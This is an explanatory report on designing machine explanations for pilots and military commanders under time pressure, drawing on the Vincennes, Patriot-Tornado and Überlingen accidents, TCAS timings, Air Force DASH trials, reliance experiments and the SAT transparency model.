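# Explaining machine recommendations to pilots and commanders under time pressure

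## What pilots and commanders need from a machine's explanation

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends an action, which a person may accept or reject. Airline crews have used simple ones for decades, and military staffs now use much larger ones to find targets and draft plans. The operator is the person who must act on the output or overrule it, such as a pilot, air traffic controller, battle manager or commander. An explanation is information given to the operator about why the machine produced a particular output. When a cockpit assistant recommends diverting to Shannon, for example, the explanation might be that the crosswind at Dublin is above the aircraft's limit.

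Two fields study such explanations. Human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, developed largely around aviation and draws on decades of accident reports. Explainable AI is younger, and much of its work concerns users who can take their time. Pilots and commanders often cannot, and reading an explanation takes up some of the time they have to decide. An operator can like an explanation and repeat it back afterwards but still decide wrongly, so neither is evidence that the explanation was worth the time it took to read.

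### Iran Air 655 and Tornado ZG710

On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian small boats near the Strait of Hormuz, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles at it. The plane was Iran Air 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and all of the roughly 290 people on board died.

The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that joins radar, displays and missile control. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes were accurate throughout and showed that the aircraft climbed steadily from take-off, stayed inside its airway and answered the ship's electronic queries with a code used by civil aircraft, though military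 aircraft can send it too.

The false picture came from the crew. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded query and reads the reply. One operator had selected the new track but left his query aimed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds, and a military aircraft on the ground there probably answered. He announced an F-14, and a colleague put that label on the ship's large screen. Then, 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, another operator began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the same readout but did not check it. The captain was following the gunboats on the large screen, which could not show altitude in real time. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

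Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another, and its makers had never advertised that it could. An operator had entered the track as "unknown-assumed enemy", and the F-14 label was also a human entry, which may be why the machine later got the blame for it. So the crew had no machine identification to accept or reject. They had correct raw data scattered over several consoles, and nothing that drew the data together or flagged that a steady climb fits an attack badly. The investigation does not support two later summaries of what Aegis showed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the system correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. An article from the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, says that the system wrongly identified a fighter and that the crew trusted it too much.

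The senior officers who signed the investigation disagreed about whether a better display would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought that a captain relying only on the system's data might not have fired. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this report was decisive, because the aircraft would still have come from a partly military airfield, ignored every warning and kept approaching. Crowe had also given the public the first account of the incident. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he described the airliner as diving and outside its corridor. All three men were judging their own forces, but Crowe's point deserves weight because correct altitude information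 would have removed only one of several reasons to fire. Crowe and Fogarty still asked the Navy to look at putting altitude on the large screen.

Fifteen years later an American Patriot battery in Kuwait made the opposite mistake and acted on a machine's wrong classification. Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks and classifies objects and can engage them with little human input. On the night of 22 March 2003 a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a British Tornado began its descent towards a nearby base. Their screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

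The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) traces the classification to very broad criteria, which the programmers had written to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although the known Iraqi threat would have justified a much narrower set. The battery received no reply because the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a lost power supply, that triggered no cockpit warning, and because the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the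 track as the aircraft's path changed.

That training suited a different war, one with heavy missile attacks, where a largely automatic mode makes sense. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, compared with some 41,000 coalition sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to lead to a friendly aircraft being shot down eventually.

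In each case, one more line of information might have helped, and it would have been about an input to the judgement more than about the reasoning. On the Vincennes, it would have shown where the military code came from. In Kuwait, it would have shown that the lack of a reply proved little, because the battery could interrogate aircraft in only one of the two modes. This is hindsight, and nobody can show that either crew would have read the line in time.

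### The basic concepts

An explanation concerns one output, whereas *transparency* is the extent to which a display shows the machine's goals, reasons, forecasts and uncertainty, whether or not anyone asks. A diversion planner that always shows the expected fuel on landing for every candidate airport is more transparent than one that shows only the name of the airport it recommends.

*Situation awareness* is the operator's grasp of what is going on. The human-factors engineer Mica Endsley gave the standard account in 1995, dividing it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot who notices that one fuel gauge is dropping faster than the other is at level one. Recognising a leak is level two, and seeing that the aircraft will not reach its destination is level three. The operator who reported a descent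 on the Vincennes failed at level one, although the correct altitude was in front of him. The Patriot crew read their symbol correctly but failed at level two, because they did not know how little it took for the software to display it. A remedy for one failure would have done little for the other, since making altitude more prominent helps people who have misread it, while people who have read a display correctly need to know what produced it.

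*Workload* is the mental effort a task requires relative to what the operator can spare. While Flight 655 approached, the captain of the Vincennes was fighting gunboats with one gun out of action, and his ship was heeling under full rudder at 30 knots. He would have had to follow any explanation while dealing with all of that.

People can rely on a machine too much or too little. *Automation bias* means following machine advice that is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) calls the first an error of commission, such as the Patriot crew's shot, and the second an error of omission, such as pilots overlooking a failed sensor because no alert sounded. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting machine advice that is right, or discounting it because a machine gave it, as when a commander rejects a sound supply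 route because it was drawn by software rather than by a staff officer. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, a captain accepts the assistant's first suggestion for a diversion but rejects the next, having just heard that the runway there is closed. Experiments on reliance must therefore include both good and bad advice.

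*AI Safety and Automation Bias* contrasts Patriot, as a case of bias towards the system, with Aegis, as a case of bias towards the human. The Aegis description fits the Vincennes only loosely. The officer advising the captain testified that "I reacted to people", meaning colleagues he had found reliable before, and he preferred their spoken reports to a readout. This resembles algorithm aversion, but the system had made no recommendation for him to reject.

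### Systems in use and on trial

The oldest and simplest of these machines in the cockpit is the collision-avoidance system. It tracks nearby aircraft by their transponders and, if one is on a collision course, gives the crew a voice command to climb or descend. Language-model cockpit assistants, which are still being tested, suggest a procedure or an airport from a description of a fault or an emergency.

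The Maven Smart System combines computer vision with other data sources to help American military staffs identify targets. The Israeli systems Gospel and Lavender generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants. Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva pool battlefield sensor data and derive recommendations from it. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell et al., 2024) lists commercial products for planning, such as Palantir's AIP, Scale AI's Donovan and Anticipe, from the French firm Thales. Anticipe links machine learning to a wargaming tool. Some of this software drafts courses of action, which are proposed plans for which forces do what, where and when. The US Air Force has tried such drafting with its battle managers under time pressure.

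Speed is the main attraction of these systems. In their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues cite an American corps that used Maven and twenty people to match the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. They add that in the 2026 war against Iran, the system brought senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. The smaller staff matters for explanation because any of the two thousand might have noticed that something looked wrong. Any incidental checking they did now falls to the twenty, who depend on what the display shows them.

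### Cockpit and command centre

An explanation that works for a captain may be useless to a commander, because they decide under different conditions. The *time budget* in the table is the time between the machine's output and the last moment when a decision still helps.

| | Cockpit | Command centre |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The captain, with a second pilot who may object | A commander acting on staff reports, sometimes with a superior's consent; in a missile battery, the crew |
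| Time budget | Seconds to avoid a collision; minutes or more for a fault or a diversion | About a minute for the Patriot crew, under four for the captain of the Vincennes; hours or days for many plans |
| Who shares the picture | Two people side by side | Many people, over voice circuits, data links and separate screens |
| Can the operator undo it? | Often, while height and fuel last | A plan, until the orders go out; a missile, only by aborting it in flight |
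| What the operator can check alone | Instruments, charts, the view outside, the aircraft's response | Other sensors and units, if the links work; for a forecast of enemy behaviour, almost nothing |

The last row probably matters most for design. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four experienced pilots, three of them test pilots, about how they work with automation. The pilots described checking by exception. They see that the hydraulic pressure needle is in the green band and move on, without working out whether 270 bar is the right pressure. Checklists work similarly, because each step should produce a known reaction and a missing reaction shows that the checklist does not fit the problem. One pilot wanted an AI system to give reasons when its advice differed from his own view, so that he could either change his mind or overrule it. These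 interviews suggest that pilots need explanations mainly when the machine's advice differs from what they expect.

The four interviewees spoke much less about explanation than about whether AI could cope with a changing situation at all, and about what human-factors researchers call clumsy automation. Such automation reduces the crew's work when there is little of it and adds to it when they are busy. This suggests that explanation may not be the main problem, since a crew would still have to dismiss a suggestion that does not fit the flight, however well it is explained. Four interviews cannot show how pilots in general think, still less how they would behave with a working assistant.

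Commanders have fewer gauges marked with normal ranges to check than pilots do. Probasco and colleagues describe a commander who must combine the numbers, condition, location and supplies of friendly forces with the same facts about the enemy, and with terrain, weather, delays and politics. Most of this information is incomplete, and all of it changes. Some machine forecasts, such as where a ballistic missile will land, rest on physics, and their explanations can cite measurements. Forecasts of what an opponent will do lack that basis, and researchers have adequately validated few of the tactical and operational models that go beyond physics. So when software rates a course of action as likely to succeed, its explanation can state the assumptions and the age and origin of the data, which lets the commander judge whether those still hold but not confirm the rating.

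The larger number of people in a command centre does not reliably make up for this. On the Vincennes, one officer jumped up and said that the contact might be a commercial flight. The captain raised a hand in acknowledgement, but nothing further came of it. On USS Sides, a frigate nearby, operators thought the aircraft was a pilgrimage flight and recalled telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not recall hearing it.

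In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg also mistook a friendly aircraft for a threat, shooting down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea after identifying it as a Houthi cruise missile. Both crew members ejected and survived. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Navy's investigators found that the captain had low situation awareness and a team unable to restore it, and that the operators on duty did not know their IFF system was failing. In the Tornado case too, the people who depended on a piece of identification equipment did not know it had stopped working. Someone then radioed the Gettysburg's strike group, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that over the next few minutes, word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread through the group, but nobody gave an order. Information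 that many people hold is of little use until it reaches the person who can act on it, in a form that makes clear they need to act.

### What an explanation is for

Researchers have tested how explanations affect trust, users' understanding of a system and task performance. For an operator with limited time, the more useful question is what the explanation is meant to achieve. Four purposes come up repeatedly.

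The most urgent need is to catch errors. The explanation has to arrive before the decision and include anything that counts against the recommendation. It would have had to tell the Patriot crew that the criteria were broad, or that a descending aircraft could meet them.

Predicting the machine means knowing what it will do next, or what it would do if the operator did something else. Patriot's other shootdown of 2003 shows why this matters. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years of involvement with the system, recounts it in *Patriot Wars*. After the loss of the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The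 batteries below him were in automatic mode, in which bringing a launcher to ready amounted to an order to fire, and the system shot down a US Navy F-18. The officer needed to know which mode the batteries were in and what his order would set off, which an explanation of why the software reported a missile would not have told him.

Operators also have to justify decisions to others, sometimes before they act. While the airliner was closing, the Vincennes reported an F-14 to the task force commander and asked him to agree to engage it. He agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link and could not verify what he was told, so the exchange took time on both sides without adding a check on the identification. Most justification comes later, to a superior, a board of inquiry or a court.

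Learning happens even later. Fogarty's team could reconstruct the engagement second by second, down to individual button presses, because Aegis had recorded it without taking any of the crew's attention.

The four purposes therefore compete less for the operator's seconds than the list suggests. Catching errors competes with any justification the operator must give before acting, and with the information for predicting the machine's behavior that changes from minute to minute, such as its current mode. Operators can learn the rest of the machine's behavior in training. Learning from events and answering to an inquiry need a good record, which can be any length. Putting that record on the live display takes up the operator's time for the benefit of someone who will read it weeks later.

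The purposes can also call for different content. A text written to justify a recommendation collects the reasons in its favour, which is close to the opposite of what someone looking for a mistake needs. Language models make this problem worse. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns commanders that these models can present wrong information confidently, fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a mistaken recommendation. A *faithful explanation* reports what determined the output. An explanation that only sounds plausible may satisfy a superior, but it doesn't help an operator find an error.

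The Army learned part of this lesson. Hawley reports that it now accepts that Patriot is not always right and teaches trainees to query the system to confirm or refute a classification. Training has not become substantially longer. Queries also take time, and the crew in Kuwait had a minute. A query helps only if the operator can ask, read the answer and still have time to hold fire.

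## Working out how much time there is to explain

To find out how long an operator will have for an explanation, a designer can work backwards from the deadline, the moment when the outcome is settled because two aircraft meet, a missile arrives or the fuel runs out. The time needed to carry out the decision comes off first, which leaves the time budget. Out of that budget the operator must also notice the output and make a choice, and only the remainder is available for reading:

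reading time = deadline − time to act − time to notice − time to decide

Suppose a battle manager receives a recommendation three minutes before it would be too late to have any effect. Passing the order and getting aircraft moving takes 70 seconds, noticing the recommendation takes 15, and weighing it 45. That leaves 50 seconds for an explanation, or about 200 words, if nothing else needs attention. A second recommendation in the same three minutes would use up all of that time, because the battle manager would have to notice and weigh it too.

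### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

TCAS, the airliner collision-avoidance system described earlier, leaves very little time for explanation. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, gives the timings in a booklet for pilots and controllers. TCAS divides the distance to another aircraft by the closing speed to get the seconds left until the two are closest. Above 20,000 feet, it announces "Traffic, traffic" at 48 seconds and gives a command such as "Climb, climb" at 35. At low altitude, the command can come as late as 15 seconds before the closest point. The software assumes that the pilot starts to respond within 5 seconds, or within 2.5 seconds if TCAS later strengthens or reverses the command.

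At cruising height, TCAS aims for a vertical gap of 600 feet. By a rough calculation, a pilot who reacts after five seconds needs about three more to reach the usual climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute, and will have climbed about 710 feet by the time the aircraft are closest. If both aircraft started at the same height and the other stays level, the pilot has about 110 feet to spare. That is four to five seconds of climbing, long enough to hear one short sentence if everything else goes to plan.

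TCAS commands come without reasons. The earlier traffic alert gives the crew 13 seconds to look for the other aircraft and get ready, though they must not manoeuvre on the alert alone. Pilots learn how the system works in the classroom and practise responding in a simulator. Even a command's wording can take too long to interpret. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" meant that the pilot should climb or descend less steeply, but some pilots did the opposite, and the designers replaced it with "Level off, level off".

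Pilots can reasonably obey TCAS without an explanation because it does one narrow job and has a long record. Its developers ran millions of simulated encounters, and the FAA estimates that near mid-air collisions are less than a tenth as frequent with TCAS as without it, even counting the few that TCAS causes. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had much weaker grounds for trusting their system.

On 1 July 2002 a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had working TCAS units. A Swiss controller, working alone and moving between two screens, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later the Tupolev's TCAS commanded a climb, while the Boeing's commanded a descent. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* gives the exchange in the Tupolev's cockpit. The copilot objected, "It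 says 'climb'", and another pilot answered that the controller "is guiding us down". The controller repeated the instruction and then misreported which side the other aircraft was on. Five seconds before the collision, the copilot said again that TCAS was commanding a climb.

The Tupolev crew had 36 seconds between the TCAS command and the collision, and they spent part of it on whether to follow TCAS or the controller, which their manuals should have settled before take-off. Their operations manual put the controller's instructions first and treated TCAS as an additional aid, and the manufacturer's guide called it a backup to air traffic control. The Boeing operator's manual clearly told crews to follow TCAS. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) counted these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the systemic causes in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). It also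 argued that a crew that stops to clarify a TCAS command may not have enough time left to avoid a collision.

A reason that took about two seconds to hear, such as "Climb, other aircraft descending", might still have ended the argument. The two TCAS units coordinate their commands, so an order to climb meant that the Boeing had received an order to descend. But a rule learned in advance takes no time to explain during the emergency. Under current FAA guidance, pilots follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller, unless the manoeuvre would endanger the aircraft or the crew can see the other aircraft and be sure of avoiding it.

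The Boeing's flight recorder data show why time budgets should use measured times. The captain, alone at the controls because the copilot had gone to the lavatory, obeyed by switching off the autopilot after about two seconds. The BFU found that the aircraft took another 12 seconds to reach the commanded rate of descent. Even with the captain's prompt response, obeying took 14 of the 36 seconds, whereas the design figures allow about eight.

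### Thousands of options an hour

TCAS gives one command at a time, but military planning tools can produce hundreds of options for a single problem, which can leave very little time for each even when the deadline is generous. The most detailed public figures come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), two-week events in Las Vegas where software companies build tools alongside the battle managers who would use them.

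Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* reports that the first DASH sprint, in April 2025, brought together American and Canadian operators. AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* quotes the organisers' claim that machine support can greatly speed up decisions and improve them.

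DASH-2 followed in July. Six companies and one military team wrote software to choose the best available weapon for a target, after watching battle managers do the job unaided. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software produced ten options in roughly eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes. Some of the machine's options were unworkable, such as an infrared-guided weapon for a cloudy day.

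The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that AI tools made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people did, and were about as accurate. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, a single fix would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

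These numbers are hard to reconcile. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, described a sixteen-fold gain in speed, but going from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold gain. One airman put the unaided time at about ten minutes. Ten options against three is only about three times as many, not 30, and 6,000 solutions to 20 problems comes to 300 each. The officials may have been describing different tools or different runs. The large gap in speed is believable, but none of the ratios is reliable enough on its own to support a staffing plan.

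At 6,000 solutions an hour, a single operator has 0.6 seconds for each, too little to read even a title. The tools ranked their solutions, so the operator could look at only the top ten. At 30 seconds per option, that takes five minutes, but 20 problems an hour allows three minutes per problem. The operator would fall two minutes further behind with each problem, before spending any time deciding or giving orders. The ranking therefore determines which options the operator reads, and explaining the first option doesn't help if the best one is ranked 40th.

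People who took 16 minutes to match weapons to a target also learned why each option was there and what was wrong with the ones they dropped. An operator who receives ten options after eight seconds knows none of this unless an explanation provides it. If the old deadline still applies, almost all of the 16 minutes are available for reading the explanation, though a commander may prefer to use them on more targets.

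DASH-3, in September 2025, moved on to whole courses of action, with American, Canadian and British operators. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, written by Henley in January 2026, reports that people working unaided took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options were valid. Henley gives no validity figure for the other tools.

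The comparison overstates the machine's advantage. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which people partly forgot under pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Experienced staff working on familiar problems with their own equipment would probably have done much better than 48%.

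Checking is still worthwhile even when 97% of options are valid. If errors are independent, a list of ten will include at least one invalid option about a quarter of the time. At 70%, the rate one DASH-2 tool achieved before it was fixed, nearly every list would include one.

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a trial called MASH, which linked tools for three steps that it had previously tried separately. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports that one captain's team completed five or six taskings with the tool, after needing 50 minutes to an hour for a single one a week earlier. If the team completed all five or six in the same hour, each took about ten minutes. That may leave plenty of time to read an explanation, but it also suggests that the team used most of the time saved to do more tasks. When DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*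 appeared in July, the Air Force was still analysing the data, and Ohlund described only an early trend towards faster decisions and more options.

*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a further DASH trial, announced on 8 September, in which a Space Force officer led a joint crew. The trial's scientific lead said that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's mental resources, but the Air Force released no figures for speed or validity. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, mentions software that measured each step of the operators' process as it happened. Similar software could record how long operators spend reading an explanation before they act, which none of the published DASH results include. In DASH-2 the tools often gave reasons for their rankings, and these reasons gave battle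 managers more confidence. But the organisers have not said whether operators who read them caught more of the invalid options.

### What people do with less time

Experiments on time pressure suggest that operators will not use the available seconds as efficiently as a time budget assumes. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft asked people to assign uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting a machine's advice. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds per decision, and the amount of the machine's reasoning on the display varied. They used the advice more accurately when the display showed more of the reasoning. The shorter deadline reduced their accuracy and raised their workload, and a highly transparent display did not cancel these effects. So a designer who has to halve the decision time cannot count on a more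 transparent display to make up for the lost time.

*Quantifying the effects of time pressure on pilot situation awareness error* (Beihang University, 2026) divides the effect of time pressure on pilots into "information filtration", in which they take in less of the available information, and "decision acceleration", in which they decide sooner. Participants in a flight simulator had to hold the right altitude after take-off while diagnosing an engine fire, under low, medium or high time pressure. The researchers tracked their eye movements and asked how much pressure they felt and how sure they were of their diagnosis. A statistical model of the two effects came within 5% of the experimental results.

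That match covers a single emergency and may not hold for others. But if both effects are real, together they reduce how much a pilot reads. A pilot with 20 seconds to spare may stop after ten and have skipped half the text by then.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) looked at when advice should arrive. Members of the public, recruited online, used logical rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. An AI recommended a medicine and gave an intermediate symptom as the reason. It chose the best medicine about 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one the rest of the time. Some participants saw the advice at once, and others only after giving a first answer. In the main experiment, with 316 people, half the groups had on-screen timers and a recommended time of one minute per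 puzzle.

| | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timers | Accuracy, without and with timers | Followed inferior or wrong advice, without and with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86, 44 | 0.66, 0.51 | – |
| Advice first | 76, 41 | 0.77, 0.74 | 41%, 59% |
| Own answer first | 79, 55 | 0.79, 0.76 | 36%, 44% |

Without the timers, the order made no significant difference. With them, seeing the advice first saved 14 seconds per puzzle and barely lowered average accuracy. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing the advice first is the better trade-off under time pressure, which holds for their puzzles. But it also changed the kind of mistakes people made. Those who saw the advice first followed poor advice much more often, and their scores held up because most of the advice was good. Where one wrongly accepted recommendation can lead to the loss of an airliner, that increase matters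 more than average accuracy.

Some participants also followed poor advice much more often than others, and these habits stayed fairly stable over the session. On hard puzzles under time pressure, those who often followed poor advice scored 70% when they had to answer before seeing the advice and 55% when they saw the advice first. The rest did about equally well either way. This was an exploratory analysis of part of the data, so the finding is more an idea for designers to test than an established result.

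In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off for the same participants. Once people had worked with a timer, they kept working fast after it was removed. If operators do the same, crews who train only for split-second engagements may rush even when they have time to check.

The participants' lives and careers did not depend on their answers. Every AI group received a reason along with the recommendation, so the experiment cannot show how much the reason itself helped.

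### A break-even rule

An explanation that fits the time budget may still not be worth reading. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz, 2013) treats this as a problem in decision theory and proposes a measure called the expected value of revealed information. The work grew out of efforts to control how much information a display showed operators at NASA's Mission Control Center.

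A simpler version of the same idea needs only a few quantities. Take an operator who will accept the machine's advice unless the explanation gives a reason to reject it. The advice is wrong with probability *p*. In that case reading reveals the error with probability *d* and avoids a loss *L*. The advice is right with probability 1 − *p*, and then reading leads the operator to reject it by mistake with probability *f*, at a cost *M*. Reading takes *t* seconds, and each second of delay costs *c*. Reading pays if

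*p·d·L* − (1 − *p*)·*f·M* > *c·t*

Say the advice is wrong one time in ten and reading reveals half of the errors, each of which would cost 100 units. Reading also causes the operator to reject 2% of good advice, at a cost of 50 each time. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, the expected harm is 0.9 × 0.02 × 50 = 0.9, and the difference is 4.1. If reading takes ten seconds, it pays as long as a second's delay costs less than 0.41 units. The limit moves a long way when one of the assumptions changes:

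| Change to the example | Net gain from reading | Reading pays while *c* is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 0.41 |
| Advice is wrong 30% of the time | 14.3 | 1.43 |
| Advice is wrong 3% of the time | 0.53 | 0.053 |
| Reading reveals only 20% of errors | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| Reading causes 10% of good advice to be rejected | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The rates of 30% and 3% correspond to the DASH tools with 70% and 97% valid options. As a tool gets better, reading an explanation of each recommendation becomes less useful, unless the remaining errors are very harmful. If *L* were 1,000 instead of 100, reading explanations from the 3% tool would be worthwhile up to a delay cost of 1.40 per second. The last row shows the danger of explanations that raise doubts indiscriminately. An explanation that makes operators reject a tenth of good advice loses nearly all the benefit it gains by catching errors.

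The rule treats every second of delay as equally harmful, which is seldom true. With a TCAS command, a second's delay does little harm while the aircraft can still gain enough height, but the same delay shortly afterwards may lead to a collision. The time budget therefore has to come first, and the rule applies only to explanations that fit within it. Reading for longer also reveals more errors, but usually fewer with each extra second, and an operator should stop once the next second is likely to do more harm than good. The rule also undervalues explanations for operators who distrust the machine, since a good reason can persuade them to accept sound advice they would otherwise reject.

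In practice, most of the terms are guesses. Trials such as DASH give some idea of *p*, though only for simulated problems and prepared data, and *t* is easy to measure. Nobody has published field measurements of *d* or *f* for pilots or commanders using a working system. Swaroop and colleagues' figures come closest, but they combine the effect of the explanation with what people would have noticed without it. An engineer can calculate *c*, the harm from delay, when two aircraft are converging, but no one has measured it for a staff choosing between plans.

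*L* and *M* are partly value judgements. On the Vincennes both were very large, because firing could kill an airliner's passengers and holding fire could kill the ship's crew. A commander can set them in advance, much as rules of engagement already do, but an operator cannot work them out during an attack.

A designer who does not know *d* can use the rule to calculate the minimum value that would justify an explanation. With the other values from the example and a loss of 0.2 units per second of delay, an explanation that takes ten seconds must reveal at least 29% of wrong recommendations to be worthwhile. A simulator trial with planted errors can test whether it does, provided the operators have their usual work to do while they read.

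## Choosing what to tell the operator

An operator can read about 40 words in ten seconds, but the full case for a diversion could fill a page. The designer must therefore choose among six kinds of content: the machine's goal, its reasons, its forecast, its confidence, the alternatives it rejected and what would change its recommendation. For a diversion to Shannon, the goal is to land within the aircraft's limits, the reason is the crosswind at Dublin, and the forecast is how much fuel will be left on landing. Cork might be a rejected alternative, and a drop in the wind at Dublin would change the recommendation.

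Some kinds of explanation expose mistakes much better than others. If the software is working from an hour-old weather report, its stated goal will still look normal. But if its stated reason includes the wind speed, a pilot who has just heard the Dublin tower report a much weaker wind will see that the figure is wrong.

### The SAT model

The most prominent scheme for sorting this content in military research is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, developed at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to describe what a display should show about an agent (software or a robot that acts with some independence).

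Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers the predicted consequences, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in those predictions, so confidence belongs mostly there. No level is devoted to rejected alternatives or to what would change the recommendation, although Chen and colleagues also want interfaces to let operators compare solutions in a "what if" mode.

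Here is the Shannon recommendation at each level, with invented figures. The reading times assume four words a second, which is optimistic for text full of numbers.

| Content | Text | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: goal and action | Divert to Shannon. Goal: land within crosswind limits. | 8 | 2 seconds |
| Levels 1 and 2: reasons added | Divert to Shannon. Goal: land within crosswind limits. Dublin's crosswind is 41 knots; the limit is 38. Cloud at Cork is below landing minimums. | 24 | 6 seconds |
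| Levels 1 to 3: forecast added | Divert to Shannon. Goal: land within crosswind limits. Dublin's crosswind is 41 knots; the limit is 38. Cloud at Cork is below landing minimums. Expected landing at 14:52 with 2.1 tonnes of fuel, 0.6 above the minimum. Chance that Shannon's crosswind exceeds the limit by then: 5%. | 47 | 12 seconds |

In Endsley's account, each level of awareness builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues allow a display to skip a level. They suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. They offered this as an example and had not tested it. For Shannon, keeping only those two parts would leave 31 words and take about eight seconds. It would also remove the crosswind at Dublin, the figure the crew could most easily check by radio.

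They also predicted that workload would rise with transparency, because operators have more to read, although the software can offset some of this by doing calculations for them. They did not expect trust to always rise, because a display that shows a machine is unreliable should make people trust it less. By that standard, a display has failed if it raises trust regardless of how good the machine is.

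In *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies committee similarly sorted transparency information by level of situation awareness. The committee expects operators to need more explanation as AI systems change, because training time is limited and operators' understanding of the system will fall behind. This weakens the case for teaching a machine's general behaviour only in training, at least when its software changes every few weeks.

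### Why this and not that

A pilot who expected to divert to Cork wants to know why the machine recommended Shannon instead, and the crosswind at Dublin does not explain that. A *contrastive explanation* gives the reason for one option over another: "Shannon rather than Cork, because cloud at Cork is below landing minimums." That takes 12 words, or three seconds. A *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have to be different for the output to change: "If Dublin's crosswind falls below 38 knots, continue to Dublin." That takes ten words and also gives the crew something to watch for after they have turned away.

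A counterfactual holds only while everything else stays the same, and in flight conditions keep changing. For example, a display may show that the system would have recommended Dublin if the wind there were lighter. Twenty minutes later the wind may have dropped, but the aircraft may no longer have the fuel to go back. A counterfactual on a live display therefore needs an expiry time or constant recalculation.

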